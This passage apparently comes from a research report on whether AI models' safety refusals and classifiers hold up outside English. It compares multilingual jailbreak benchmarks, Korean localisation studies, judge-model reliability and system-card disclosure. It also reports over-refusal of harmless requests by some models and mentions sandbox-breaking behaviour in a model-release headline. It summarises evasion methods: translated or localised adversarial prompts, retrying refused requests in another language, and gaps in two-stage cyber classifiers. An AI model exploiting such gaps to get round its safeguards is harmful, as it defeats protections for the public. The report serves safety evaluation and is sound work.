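- γ is the difficulty that a language adds across all models and prompts.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, after allowing for everything else.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so if α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0, the probability of a safe response is 88 per cent. Suppose that in another language δ = −0.3, γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. The expression in square brackets falls from 2 to 1, and the probability falls to 73 per cent. An ordinary failure rate would show only that unsafe responses had risen from 12 to 27 per cent. The formula attributes half of the drop in the bracketed expression to the language (γ), three-tenths to the model (δ) and a fifth to the prompt (τ).

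The distinction between δ and τ matters because a developer could improve δ with more safety training, whereas a high τ may only mean that someone translated the prompt badly. Among the prompts with the most extreme values, the researchers found six severe mistranslations, including one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it. But translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ overall. High τ values were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and for physical harms such as theft and weapons.

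### When English is the least safe language

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave unsafe responses most often in English, contrary to the earlier rule.

| Model family | Unsafe responses across all languages (%) | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2–6.6 | none |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8 | none |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1 | all 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0 | all 4 |

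xAI's Grok configurations gave unsafe responses more often in English (22.0 per cent) than in Bengali (12.3 per cent). GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the earlier studies.

Most of the 22 configurations are the same few models at different settings, so they are not independent. When Zhang, Patel and colleagues repeated the study with another set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but the group now included eight GPT configurations and had eight fewer from Grok. The pattern appears on more than one benchmark, but which models show it depends on the prompts.

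The researchers used a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, to check whether Grok had understood the requests it refused. Only 2.2 per cent of the refusals were failures to understand, and after correcting for these, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe than every low-resource language. This is good evidence that Grok's pattern is real, although the researchers did not run the full check on the other model families.

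In weaker models, a lower attack success rate outside English may reflect a lack of ability rather than effective safeguards. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that attacks on the open model Aya 101 succeeded 35 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English, but warned that such a drop indicates safety only if the model understood the prompts. In the same study, the success rate against GPT-4o mini rose from 18 per cent in English to 41 per cent in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* set aside a group of prompts asking for song lyrics because Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the lyrics in English but appeared safer in Yoruba only because it could not write fluent lyrics in that language.

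Zhang, Patel and colleagues also tested whether their formula could predict results in a language they hadn't used to build it. Given one safe and one unsafe response, the formula assigned the safe one the higher probability 87.5 per cent of the time, while simple averages by language did no better than chance. That is encouraging for anyone who can't test every language, but the researchers built the formula using data from nine languages, not from English alone.

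### The joint test in ten languages

In a January 2026 paper, Vij and colleagues describe a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The participating institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages and ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, non-violent crime, violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). None of the five categories covers CBRN uplift.

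People then judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. On average, they accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's, but the paper does not identify which model got which score. Most other languages scored slightly below English, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin Chinese, but none scored more than about 10 to 15 points lower. With up to 699 prompts per language and a single run, a 3-point gap could be chance, but a 10-point gap is too large to dismiss that way.

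The table gives the main findings by language, together with how often a judge model disagreed with the human annotators.

| Language | Judge disagreed with people (%) | Main finding on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 or less | Weaker on privacy than other languages |
| Cantonese | 5 or less | No significant difference from English, in a smaller test |
| Malay | 5 or less | Some warnings followed by harmful advice |
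| Kiswahili | 5 or less | About 50% acceptable on jailbreaking for at least one model |
| Korean | 6.7 | About 50% acceptable on jailbreaking for at least one model |
| French | 8.3 | Refusals often indirect |
| Farsi | 8.9 | More invented or meaningless answers |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6 | Some warnings followed by harmful advice |
| Telugu | 15.0 | Some warnings followed by harmful advice, and more meaningless answers |
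| Japanese | 18.9 | About 50% acceptable on jailbreaking for at least one model |

English was also weaker on privacy. Acceptability in English was about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories, so language alone was a poor guide to a model's safety.

The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the gap between English and any other language. A developer that relied on the judge model could therefore find a gap that doesn't exist or miss a real one. The most common mistake was to accept a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice, which leads an automated test to undercount failures.

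Better judges may reduce the problem. In Zhang, Patel and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 agreed with two human evaluators on 93.2 to 96.6 per cent of a sample of 300 responses, although the evaluators had to use Google Translate for most of the languages. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports agreement of only 0.56 between a judge model and a native Telugu speaker, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The speaker could see the judge's verdicts, so true agreement may be lower.

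### Counting failures in one direction

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports research on ten models by Welo Data (2026), a company that sells multilingual training data. In 78 low-resource languages, the models gave unsafe answers to an average of between 21.9 and 44.4 per cent of the requests they had handled safely in English.

A measure that includes only requests handled safely in English can detect failures that occur only in the other language, but it misses those that occur only in English. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 35 of 100 requests in English and 19 of the same 100 in Bengali, close to the actual rates for Grok's non-reasoning configurations. If 13 requests fail in both languages, 22 fail only in English and 6 fail only in Bengali. The measure would include only the 65 requests that were safe in English and report a Bengali failure rate of 6 in 65,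 or 9 per cent. Because it leaves out the 22 requests that failed only in English, Bengali would appear to have a safety gap even though the model is safer overall in Bengali.

Random variation can also produce failures on this measure. If a tester ran the same English prompts twice, some that passed the first time would probably fail the second time. A fair comparison needs a repeated English run to show how many failures occur without a change of language.

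A developer that has already tested its model in English may want to know how often the requests that passed will fail in another language, and the measure answers that question. It doesn't show whether the model is less safe overall in that language.

### Results from newer models

Some recent models refuse consistently in dozens of languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded 200 harmful English requests into variants in 60 languages and tested eight open models. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

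| Model | Unsafe answers to the original English requests (%) | Unsafe answers to translated variants (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 |

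Olmo's results show the risk of relying on English tests most clearly. Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the 200 original English requests, and neither did GPT-OSS, but Olmo failed on 13.7 per cent of the translated variants. Llama failed most often in English. The variants also changed some details in each request, so language may not account for the whole difference.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave unsafe answers no more than 2 per cent of the time in a test across European languages. It almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the request, which suggests that at least some models can apply an English refusal very broadly. But GPT-OSS achieved its low failure rate partly by refusing too much. It refused 31.8 per cent of supposedly harmless requests, though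 this figure probably overstates the problem because some of those requests seemed harmful to human reviewers.

Safeguards that hold on average across 60 languages can still be weak in one of them. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), when Gemma 4 31B answered without using a tool, its rate of harmful answers ranged from 1.7 to 24.5 per cent across seven languages and was highest in Igbo, a Nigerian language. *LinguaSafe* (2025) found that safety varied considerably even between languages with similar amounts of text.

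The type of request also matters. When Neuwinger and colleagues added adversarial wording to localised prompts (prompts adapted to another country, not just translated), the failure rate of Apertus 1.5 rose from 1.8 to 24.6 per cent, while Qwen3.5's stayed below 0.1 per cent. *PowerBench* cites a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski in which language significantly affected harmful output in longer conversations but not in single requests. A developer that tested only direct questions could therefore miss most of the gap between English and other languages.

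*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that under one kind of attack, Grok 4.1 Fast responded safely 97 per cent of the time in English and 3 per cent in Chinese. The Grok family showed the opposite pattern on MultiJail, where English was the least safe language. Both results could be correct, because the two studies used different kinds of request.

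English safeguards are also far from secure against a persistent attacker. Ma and colleagues tried 30 kinds of attack on 100 harmful requests. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models, withstood all 30 on only 6 requests. An attacker who can try many methods may not need to switch languages, although switching languages was one of the methods tested.

### Classifiers by language

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that two recent safety classifiers, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, cover 17 and 119 languages, but their multilingual training data relies substantially on machine-translated English examples. Such examples can teach a classifier to recognise an English threat put into Thai, but not a threat that only a Thai speaker would write.

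Ma and colleagues tested this difference by using general-purpose models as classifiers. They used a standard multilingual set, PolyGuardPrompt, and a second set based on the laws and safety guidelines of countries where each language is spoken. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe items that a classifier flags with the share of flagged items that are actually unsafe. A perfect score is 1. The table gives GPT-5.2's scores in five languages.

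| What GPT-5.2 judged | English | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Standard answers | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Country-specific requests | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Country-specific answers | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On the standard set, language made almost no difference. On the country-specific set, GPT-5.2 was slightly better at judging requests in Arabic than in English but much worse at judging answers. A developer that screens only requests would see no problem in Arabic, but one that relies on screening answers would miss many harmful ones. The other four models generally scored lower than GPT-5.2 on the country-specific set, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.26 on answers in Arabic and 0.49 in English.

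The country-specific questions differ between languages, so some of them may be harder. The models were also following a general instruction to judge safety, and a classifier trained to block biological weapons requests might do better or worse. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites separate evidence that English-centred classifiers became much less accurate when researchers fully adapted prompts to African languages rather than only translating them.

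Classifiers that supervise agents have had less scrutiny. They judge whether an action, such as running a command, is safe given the user's request. According to *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), developers trained or evaluated existing classifiers on English benchmarks, and none reported whether the language of the request affected the classifiers' decisions.

### Where to expect weaker safeguards

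Safeguards are most likely to be weaker in languages that the model understands well enough to be useful but that appeared little in its safety training. For many models, Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and Javanese fit this description. The risk increases if the user is trying to trick the model or has a long conversation with it. It also increases when a classifier was trained mainly on translated English and the request concerns local names or events.

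A thoroughly trained model's safeguards against direct requests will probably weaken little, if at all, in well-resourced languages. Results for Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS suggest that the same can be true in many low-resource languages. Safeguards can be stronger outside English if a model is unusually permissive in English, as Grok and Llama 3.3 were on some tests. Developers may also train stricter refusals on a local subject. *PowerBench* cites research by Pan and Xu (2026) showing that Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English.

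It is uncertain how far this applies to CBRN weapons. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused others, which suggests that a gap in ordinary refusals would extend to biology and chemistry. But weapons were also among the subjects where results for individual prompts differed most between languages. Apart from a paired English and Korean test that includes CBRNE questions, the multilingual studies mostly cover everyday crime, privacy and offensive content. Developers also often protect their strongest models with dedicated CBRN classifiers, and an English pass rate for the model's own refusals does not measure how well those classifiers work in Telugu.

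## What did a paired English and Korean test of security threats find?

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models on matched English and Korean requests for help with weapons and other security threats. The study came from the data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. On average, the models' answers were less harmful in Korean, the opposite of what the early research on translated prompts would suggest.

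### Separating language from setting

The benchmark extends *FORTRESS*, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), and contains 1,235 tasks. Of these, 389 concern CBRNE weapons (120 on explosives, 107 on chemical weapons, 85 on biological weapons and 77 on radiological or nuclear weapons). Another 382 concern crime and fraud, 370 concern political violence and terrorism, and 94 concern leaks of sensitive information about military sites and infrastructure.

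For each task, specialists wrote a harmful request worded to get past a model's safeguards, and up to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the response. They also wrote a harmless request on the same topic, which a model should answer. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

In 670 tasks, the request depends on a particular country, for example because it mentions an American agency or law. Each of these tasks has four versions.

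| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | Original prompt | References replaced with Korean ones |
| Korean | Translated only | References replaced, then translated |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of language, and comparing the columns shows the effect of setting. A test that only translates its prompts lacks the right-hand column, so it can't measure the effect of setting. The other 565 tasks contain no local references, so they need only an English and a Korean version.

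To localise a prompt, contributors had to find a Korean institution or place with a similar role and scale, translate the prompt, and then translate it back into English to check the meaning. This took 30 to 60 minutes per task, compared with 10 to 25 for translation alone.

Five of the models are closed, available only through the developer's service: GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five are open models that anyone can download: DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3. The other four come from South Korean companies: HyperCLOVA X, Kanana 2, K-EXAONE and Solar Open.

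### The harm score

Lee and colleagues grade each response with a tier-weighted risk score:

TRS = 100 × Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if the response contains the kind of harmful content that grading question i checks for, and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ ranges from 1 to 3, depending on the kind of content and the domain. For CBRNE, the lowest tier is identifying a dangerous material, the middle tier is explaining how to obtain it, and the highest tier is explaining how to make or deliver a weapon.

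The verdicts in this example are invented.

| Does the response... | Weight | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| identify a relevant material? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| explain how to obtain it? | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| explain how to make a weapon from it? | 3 | Yes | No |
| explain how to deliver the weapon? | 3 | No | No |

The English response scores 6 out of 9, or 67 out of 100, and the Korean one scores 3 out of 9, or 33. Without weights, the scores would be 75 and 50. The weights widen the gap because the Korean response lacks one of the most serious kinds of content. A complete refusal scores 0.

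Three judge models (HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2) answered the grading questions by majority vote. Lee and colleagues chose this panel from 2,024 possible combinations by comparing the judges' verdicts with those of two human annotators on 97 tasks. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.74 out of 1 between the panel and the human consensus, and 0.87 between the two annotators. All three judges are among the 14 models tested, which is not ideal.

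The judges were less reliable in Korean. The correlation between the panel's scores and the human scores was 0.86 for the original English prompts and 0.75 for those translated into Korean. The panel's score for a single response differed from the human score by 11 points on average, about as much as the gap between the languages. Random errors of this size largely cancel out over thousands of responses, but a tendency to overlook harmful content in Korean would make the Korean responses look safer than they are. When the researchers compared the languages using the human verdicts alone, all five models in this smaller sample still scored lower in Korean, although only two of the differences were statistically significant.

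### Less harmful help in Korean

The table shows how far the average score fell when only the language changed, and when only the setting changed.

| Domain | Fall from English to Korean (points) | Fall from American to Korean setting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CBRNE | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Political violence and terrorism | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| Crime and fraud | 12.8 | 4.1 |
| Information leaks | 12.9 | 3.3 |
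| All tasks | 10.2 | 4.5 |

Every fall in the table is statistically significant. For CBRNE, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the language effect runs from 6.4 to 9.3 points.

On tasks without local references, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean than in English. Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro were the exceptions. The drops varied widely, and the largest was Mistral Large 3's, at 28 points. The model mattered more than the language, since average scores ranged from 6 for the safest model to 51 for the least safe.

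All 14 models also scored lower when an English request was set in South Korea instead of the United States. Both versions were in English, so a poor command of Korean can't explain the lower scores. The models may have known less about Korean institutions, or the references to South Korea may have made them more cautious.

For two of the Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the language effect was 7 to 8 points smaller when the request had a Korean setting. A developer that translated American scenarios without localising them would therefore overestimate how much safer these models are in Korean. Scale's first summary reported this pattern in many models, but the ICML abstract of *ROK-FORTRESS* reports it only for a subset. HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open did not show it, so it isn't general to South Korean models.

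Korean was also the less safe language in many cases, which the averages don't show. The researchers examined 1,048 pairs in which a model refused a request in one language and complied in the other. The model complied only in English in 711 pairs and only in Korean in 336. A bilingual attacker could therefore still gain by retrying refused English requests in Korean.

### Refusals and the content of answers

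A lower score can mean that a model refused more often or that its answers contained less harmful content. These correspond roughly to safeguards (r) and capability (c) in the formula for expected uplift.

The models refused more harmful requests in Korean than in English. The refusal rate rose from 61.2 to 65.9 per cent for closed models and from 23.2 to 26.5 per cent for open ones. For open models, the extra refusals would explain only 3.3 points of the 13.7-point fall in the average score, even if each had replaced a response with the maximum score of 100. For closed models, they could account for much of the 4.0-point fall.

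Lee and colleagues then compared only the responses that were not refusals. Twelve of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful content in Korean, and the exceptions were again Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The average gap across all 14 models was 9.9 points. The gap was 4.3 points for GPT-5.2, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.4 for Mistral Large 3.

This result could reflect safeguards as well as weaker capability in Korean, because safeguards can also affect answers that aren't refusals. The model that sorted responses into refusals and answers counted a partial, general or heavily qualified reply as an answer. If a model understood a request perfectly but deliberately gave a vague reply, that reply would therefore stay in the comparison and score low. The models may also have answered a different mix of requests in each language, and some requests call for more harmful detail than others.

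### What happened with plain requests

The researchers also reduced each harmful prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences, without the wording designed to get past safeguards. They recorded only whether the model complied. On average, models complied with 9.6 per cent of these requests, and the gap between English and Korean almost disappeared.

| Models | Fall in harm score in Korean, adversarial prompts (points) | Fall in compliance in Korean, plain requests (percentage points) |
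|---|---|---|
| Closed | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Open | 13.7 | −6.0 |
| All 14 | about 10 | 0.9 |

The negative figure means that open models complied more often in Korean. The overall gap is only 0.9 points because the two groups' gaps partly cancel out. Among the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X complied 15.0 points less often in Korean and Kanana 2 complied 7.1 points less often, while K-EXAONE and Solar Open complied at nearly the same rate in both languages.

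The drop from 10 points to 0.9 partly reflects a change of measure, because the harm score grades the content of a response and the compliance rate does not. Refusal rates are more comparable. Closed models refused 4.7 points more often in Korean when the prompts were adversarial and 4.5 points more often when they were plain, so this gap hardly depended on the wording. Open models went from refusing 3.3 points more often in Korean to refusing 6.0 points less often.

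A model can comply with more requests in Korean than in English without giving more harmful help overall. If an open model complied with 14 per cent of plain requests in English and 20 per cent in Korean, but its Korean answers contained on average 70 per cent as much harmful content, the total would be the same in both languages. Nobody graded the content of the answers to the plain requests, so it is unclear whether the open models gave more harmful help in Korean or in English.

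### Why the Korean scores were lower

One explanation is that the adversarial prompts were tuned to English. They were refined repeatedly against GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, and a prompt that depends on particular phrasing or cultural references may stop working in translation. The results for open models support this explanation, because their apparent caution in Korean reversed without the tuned wording. If this explanation is right, the Korean scores understate what a Korean speaker could get by refining prompts in Korean. Because the benchmark started from English prompts, it doesn't test whether prompts developed in Korean lose their effect in English.

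Models may also be more cautious in Korean whether or not a request is harmful. Closed models refused 7.0 per cent of the harmless requests in English, 11.3 per cent in Korean, and 14.7 per cent when the request was also set in South Korea. For open models, the figures were 4.6, 5.9 and 7.9 per cent. This caution reduces risk, but the protection is fragile. Developers have commercial reasons to stop their models from refusing harmless questions from Korean customers, and doing so could also weaken the models' refusal of harmful ones.

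There is also some evidence that models show better judgement in Korean. Lee and colleagues examined the written reasoning of models that behaved differently in the two languages. They suggest that when models recognise a manipulative prompt, they refuse it more reliably in Korean, but caution that this analysis can't establish a cause.

Weaker capability in Korean would explain why answers contained less harmful content even when the model didn't refuse. Lee and colleagues do not include this in their two main hypotheses, and they did not test helpful-only models, which would have been the clearest check. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because HyperCLOVA X and K-EXAONE, which their developers optimised for Korean, also gave less harmful content in Korean when they answered, by 19.0 and 14.8 points. But these models could still be better at technical subjects in English.

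For closed models, general caution is the best-supported explanation, because refusals still rose with plain requests. For open models, the tuning of the prompts probably explains much of the gap. How much capability contributed in either group is unknown.

### Korean studies that found the opposite

Other studies from 2026 instead found that localised Korean prompts drew more harmful answers. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce such prompts on a large scale. A language model replaces the specific details of an English prompt, such as the act, the target and the method, with labelled gaps. It then fills the gaps with material from Korean laws, court decisions, news and online forums. In the paper's tests, these prompts were more effective than direct translations at drawing harmful answers.

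In *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) used the same method in four languages, with 500 localised prompts and 500 direct translations in each. They tested four small open models. In Korean, localised prompts drew harmful answers 38.2 per cent of the time, compared with 29.1 per cent for direct translations. The rate was also higher for localised prompts in Japanese (by 7.9 points), Khmer (8.5) and Thai (11.8). For Korean prompts about security threats, the difference was 19.5 points, although that category would contain only about 40 prompts if the researchers divided the prompts evenly among categories.

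Choi and colleagues did not include English prompts in their comparison, so their results do not contradict the finding that models were safer in Korean than in English. The two studies do disagree about the effect of a local setting. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, giving a Korean-language request a Korean setting lowered the harm score for 11 of 14 models. The studies may differ partly because they localised prompts differently. Lee and colleagues' contributors replaced local references with close equivalents and otherwise kept the request the same. The *CAGE* method also makes prompts clearer and more detailed, which may be part of why its localised prompts draw more harmful answers.

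*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) compares English with Korean, using prompts that combine text and images. The rate of harmful answers rose from 29.4 per cent for the original English prompts to 38.2 per cent for localised Korean ones. Only 8 to 10 per cent of the original text prompts contained anything cultural to adapt, so most of the increase probably came from the Korean language or the altered images. In a separate test of one model, localisation added only 2.7 points.

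These results conflict less with *ROK-FORTRESS* than they seem to. Choi and colleagues tested only open models, and open models were also the group that complied more often with plain requests in Korean. Neither their translated prompts nor the English originals in *KSAFE-MM* had been refined against leading English-centred models, so there was less refinement for translation to undo. Whether a model looks safer in Korean or in English may therefore depend on which models testers choose and how they write the prompts.

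### Uplift and other languages

*ROK-FORTRESS* does not measure uplift, because it has no baseline. The researchers did not test participants on tasks with and without a model, nor did they compare the responses with what a search engine provides, so a response can score highly for information that is already easy to find. The judges also could not test whether instructions would work, and for information leaks the researchers explicitly scored whether a response appeared to disclose information, not whether that information was accurate.

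The results also come from a single pair of languages, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Korean has far more digital text than Yoruba or Igbo, and several companies build models specifically for it. A model that learned to be cautious in Korean may not be cautious in a language its developer barely considered.

The researchers' supplementary test shows that Korean could be a misleading substitute for other languages. They tested 13 recent models in ten languages on MultiJail, the set of everyday harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues also used. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 24.5 per cent of the time in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2 per cent of the time in the high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gap was less than half a percentage point. But Mistral Large 3, whose harm score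 fell further in Korean than any other model's, gave unsafe answers 8.8 percentage points more often in the low-resource languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models in Choi and colleagues' study, the gap was 17.4 points.

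## What do developers' reports say about language coverage?

A system card is often the main public account of how a developer tested a model for dangerous capabilities. To judge risk in other languages from a card, readers need to know which languages the developer tested and how the model did in each. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the languages used in tests of general knowledge and ordinary harmful requests, but not those used in tests of biology, chemistry or hacking.

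Reports on xAI's Grok 4, Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 allow a limited comparison with Anthropic's. The comparison doesn't include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Chinese developers, so it doesn't show whether they disclose more or less than Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's card names

| Kind of test | Languages | Results for each language |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Not stated | No |
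| Cyber capability | Not stated | No |
| Cyber classifiers | Not stated | No |
| Harmful requests, single message | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian | No |
| Harmful requests, long conversation | Not stated | No |
| General knowledge | 42 languages in one test and 11 in another | No |

The table describes the September card. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026) and may have changed its practice since September.

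Anthropic may have tested in languages other than English even where the language is "not stated." For some of its classifier tests, the company took samples from real traffic, which could include any language its customers use. Contractors trying to get past the safeguards may also have switched languages without Anthropic mentioning it, but a reader can't assume that they did.

Anthropic reports other test conditions much more precisely than language. It specifies whether each test used Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 or a helpful-only version, and often how many attempts the model had and whether it could search the web. Anthropic acknowledges in the card's introduction that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but it doesn't apply this warning to the dangerous-capability results.

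### Biology and chemistry

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. If the model scored just over 0.01 lower in another language on the first virology task, it would fall below the 0.80 mark. On the Virology Capabilities Test, its score would have to fall by more than 60 per cent to reach the human experts' average.

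Neither drop would affect Anthropic's main decision. The company already treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. The corresponding safeguards apply regardless of how well the model would score in Hindi. At this threshold, whether those safeguards work in Hindi matters more than the score.

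Anthropic relies on the model not reaching the higher threshold, CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't do this, partly because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

If Anthropic ran these tests in English, the conclusion probably applies to most other languages. The weaknesses don't appear to be specific to English, and a well-resourced team could hire translators. The main exception would be if the model had learned a specialised literature in another language well and the testers never asked about it.

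There is less reason to think the CB-1 evidence carries over to other languages, because the results depended on who was using the model. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Its science fellows, who tried to design a harmful agent as part of the exercise, needed their expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers.

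Both skills depend partly on language, but the card describes only the participants' expertise, not the languages they worked in. Anthropic's definition of CB-1 also doesn't mention language, though it describes the user's technical background, such as a science degree.

Amazon's report on Nova 2.0 Lite doesn't name a language for its biology and chemistry tests either, so Anthropic's omission is not unusual.

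### Cyber tests and classifiers

Anthropic doesn't name a language for its cyber tests either, but this matters less because the material is almost entirely code. In the four tests, the model has to find or exploit flaws in software such as web browsers and the Linux kernel. In one, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against weaknesses in an old version of Firefox. Translating the instructions competently into a language with plenty of training text would probably change the results little.

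The same design leaves out the parts of an attack in which language matters most. None of the four tests requires the model to deceive an employee or search through a company's emails. Even with a complete list of languages, readers therefore couldn't tell how well Mythos 5.1 does either task in Portuguese or Japanese.

The language of the classifier tests matters far more. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, and Anthropic relies on classifiers to keep users from accessing its most dangerous cyber skills. When the classifiers flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. If they miss a harmful request in Igbo, only Fable 5.1's own refusal training can prevent it from helping.

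Anthropic screens cyber requests in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and sends any conversation that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model for review. The system then combines the results from both to decide whether to block the conversation.

The second stage checks only the requests that the probe forwards to it. For example, if the probe forwards 99 per cent of harmful requests in English and the second stage blocks 99 per cent of those, the system stops about 98 per cent overall. If the probe forwards only 80 per cent in another language, the system can stop at most 80 per cent in that language, however good the second stage is.

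*PowerBench* gives some reason to expect the probe to work across languages, because it found signs of harmful meaning in models' internal activity even when the models failed to refuse. The second stage may depend more on the languages in its training data. Anthropic says this data consisted of harmful cyber conversations, which it expanded with simulated attacks and weighted towards long agent tasks, but it doesn't name the languages.

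Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every harmful example in Anthropic's main coverage test, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing which languages the examples were in. It would be quite good evidence about Korean if a tenth of the examples were in Korean, but no evidence if they were all in English.

Outside testers also tried to defeat the cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs sent more than 6,700. Neither found a method that worked across all tasks. Anthropic judges the severity of such methods by how much capability they unlock, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to discover. A weakness that appeared whenever someone wrote in a particular language would rate highly on ease of use and discovery, because translation is free and switching languages is obvious to try. The testers therefore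 had good reason to check for one, but the card doesn't say whether they did.

Language coverage became more important with Fable 5.2. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 60 per cent fewer cyber requests and 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms, which would benefit legitimate users. But a new weakness in a language that accounts for 1 per cent of traffic would barely change an overall figure.

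### Refusals in seven languages

Anthropic gives the most information about languages for its tests of single harmful requests, which cover 16 subjects in seven languages. It runs these tests without the classifiers that protect the released product, so they measure the model's own refusals. Fable 5.1 responded safely 94.67 per cent of the time through Anthropic's API with no added instructions, and 99.53 per cent of the time on claude.ai, where standing instructions include safety reminders.

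The seven languages in which Anthropic tested refusals are all major world languages with a substantial amount of digital text. They don't include the languages in which earlier studies found the weakest safeguards, such as Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and Javanese. Yet Yoruba and Igbo are among the 42 languages in which Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's general knowledge. The company therefore has some evidence of how capable the model is in these two languages, but the card contains no evidence of whether it refuses harmful requests in them.

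The single-request test may also miss the language effect that Marx and Dunaiski found only in longer conversations. Anthropic tests long conversations too, with another Claude model playing the user, but the card doesn't list the languages used. In those tests, without added instructions, the new model did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons.

A new set of long conversations about influence operations covers 16 scenarios, with ten conversations for each. One of its subjects is adapting a government's message for new audiences, which often means writing in another language. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the simulated users asked for text in other languages, or which languages they asked for.

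If each of the seven languages has the same number of prompts, the failure rate in the worst one can't exceed seven times the average. On claude.ai the average was 0.47 per cent, so no language can have a failure rate above about 3.3 per cent. That is reassuring for ordinary requests in those seven languages. Without the added instructions, the average was 5.33 per cent, so the limit is about 37 per cent, which rules out very little. For example, six languages could each have a failure rate of 4 per cent and the seventh 13 per cent.

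### The missing breakdown

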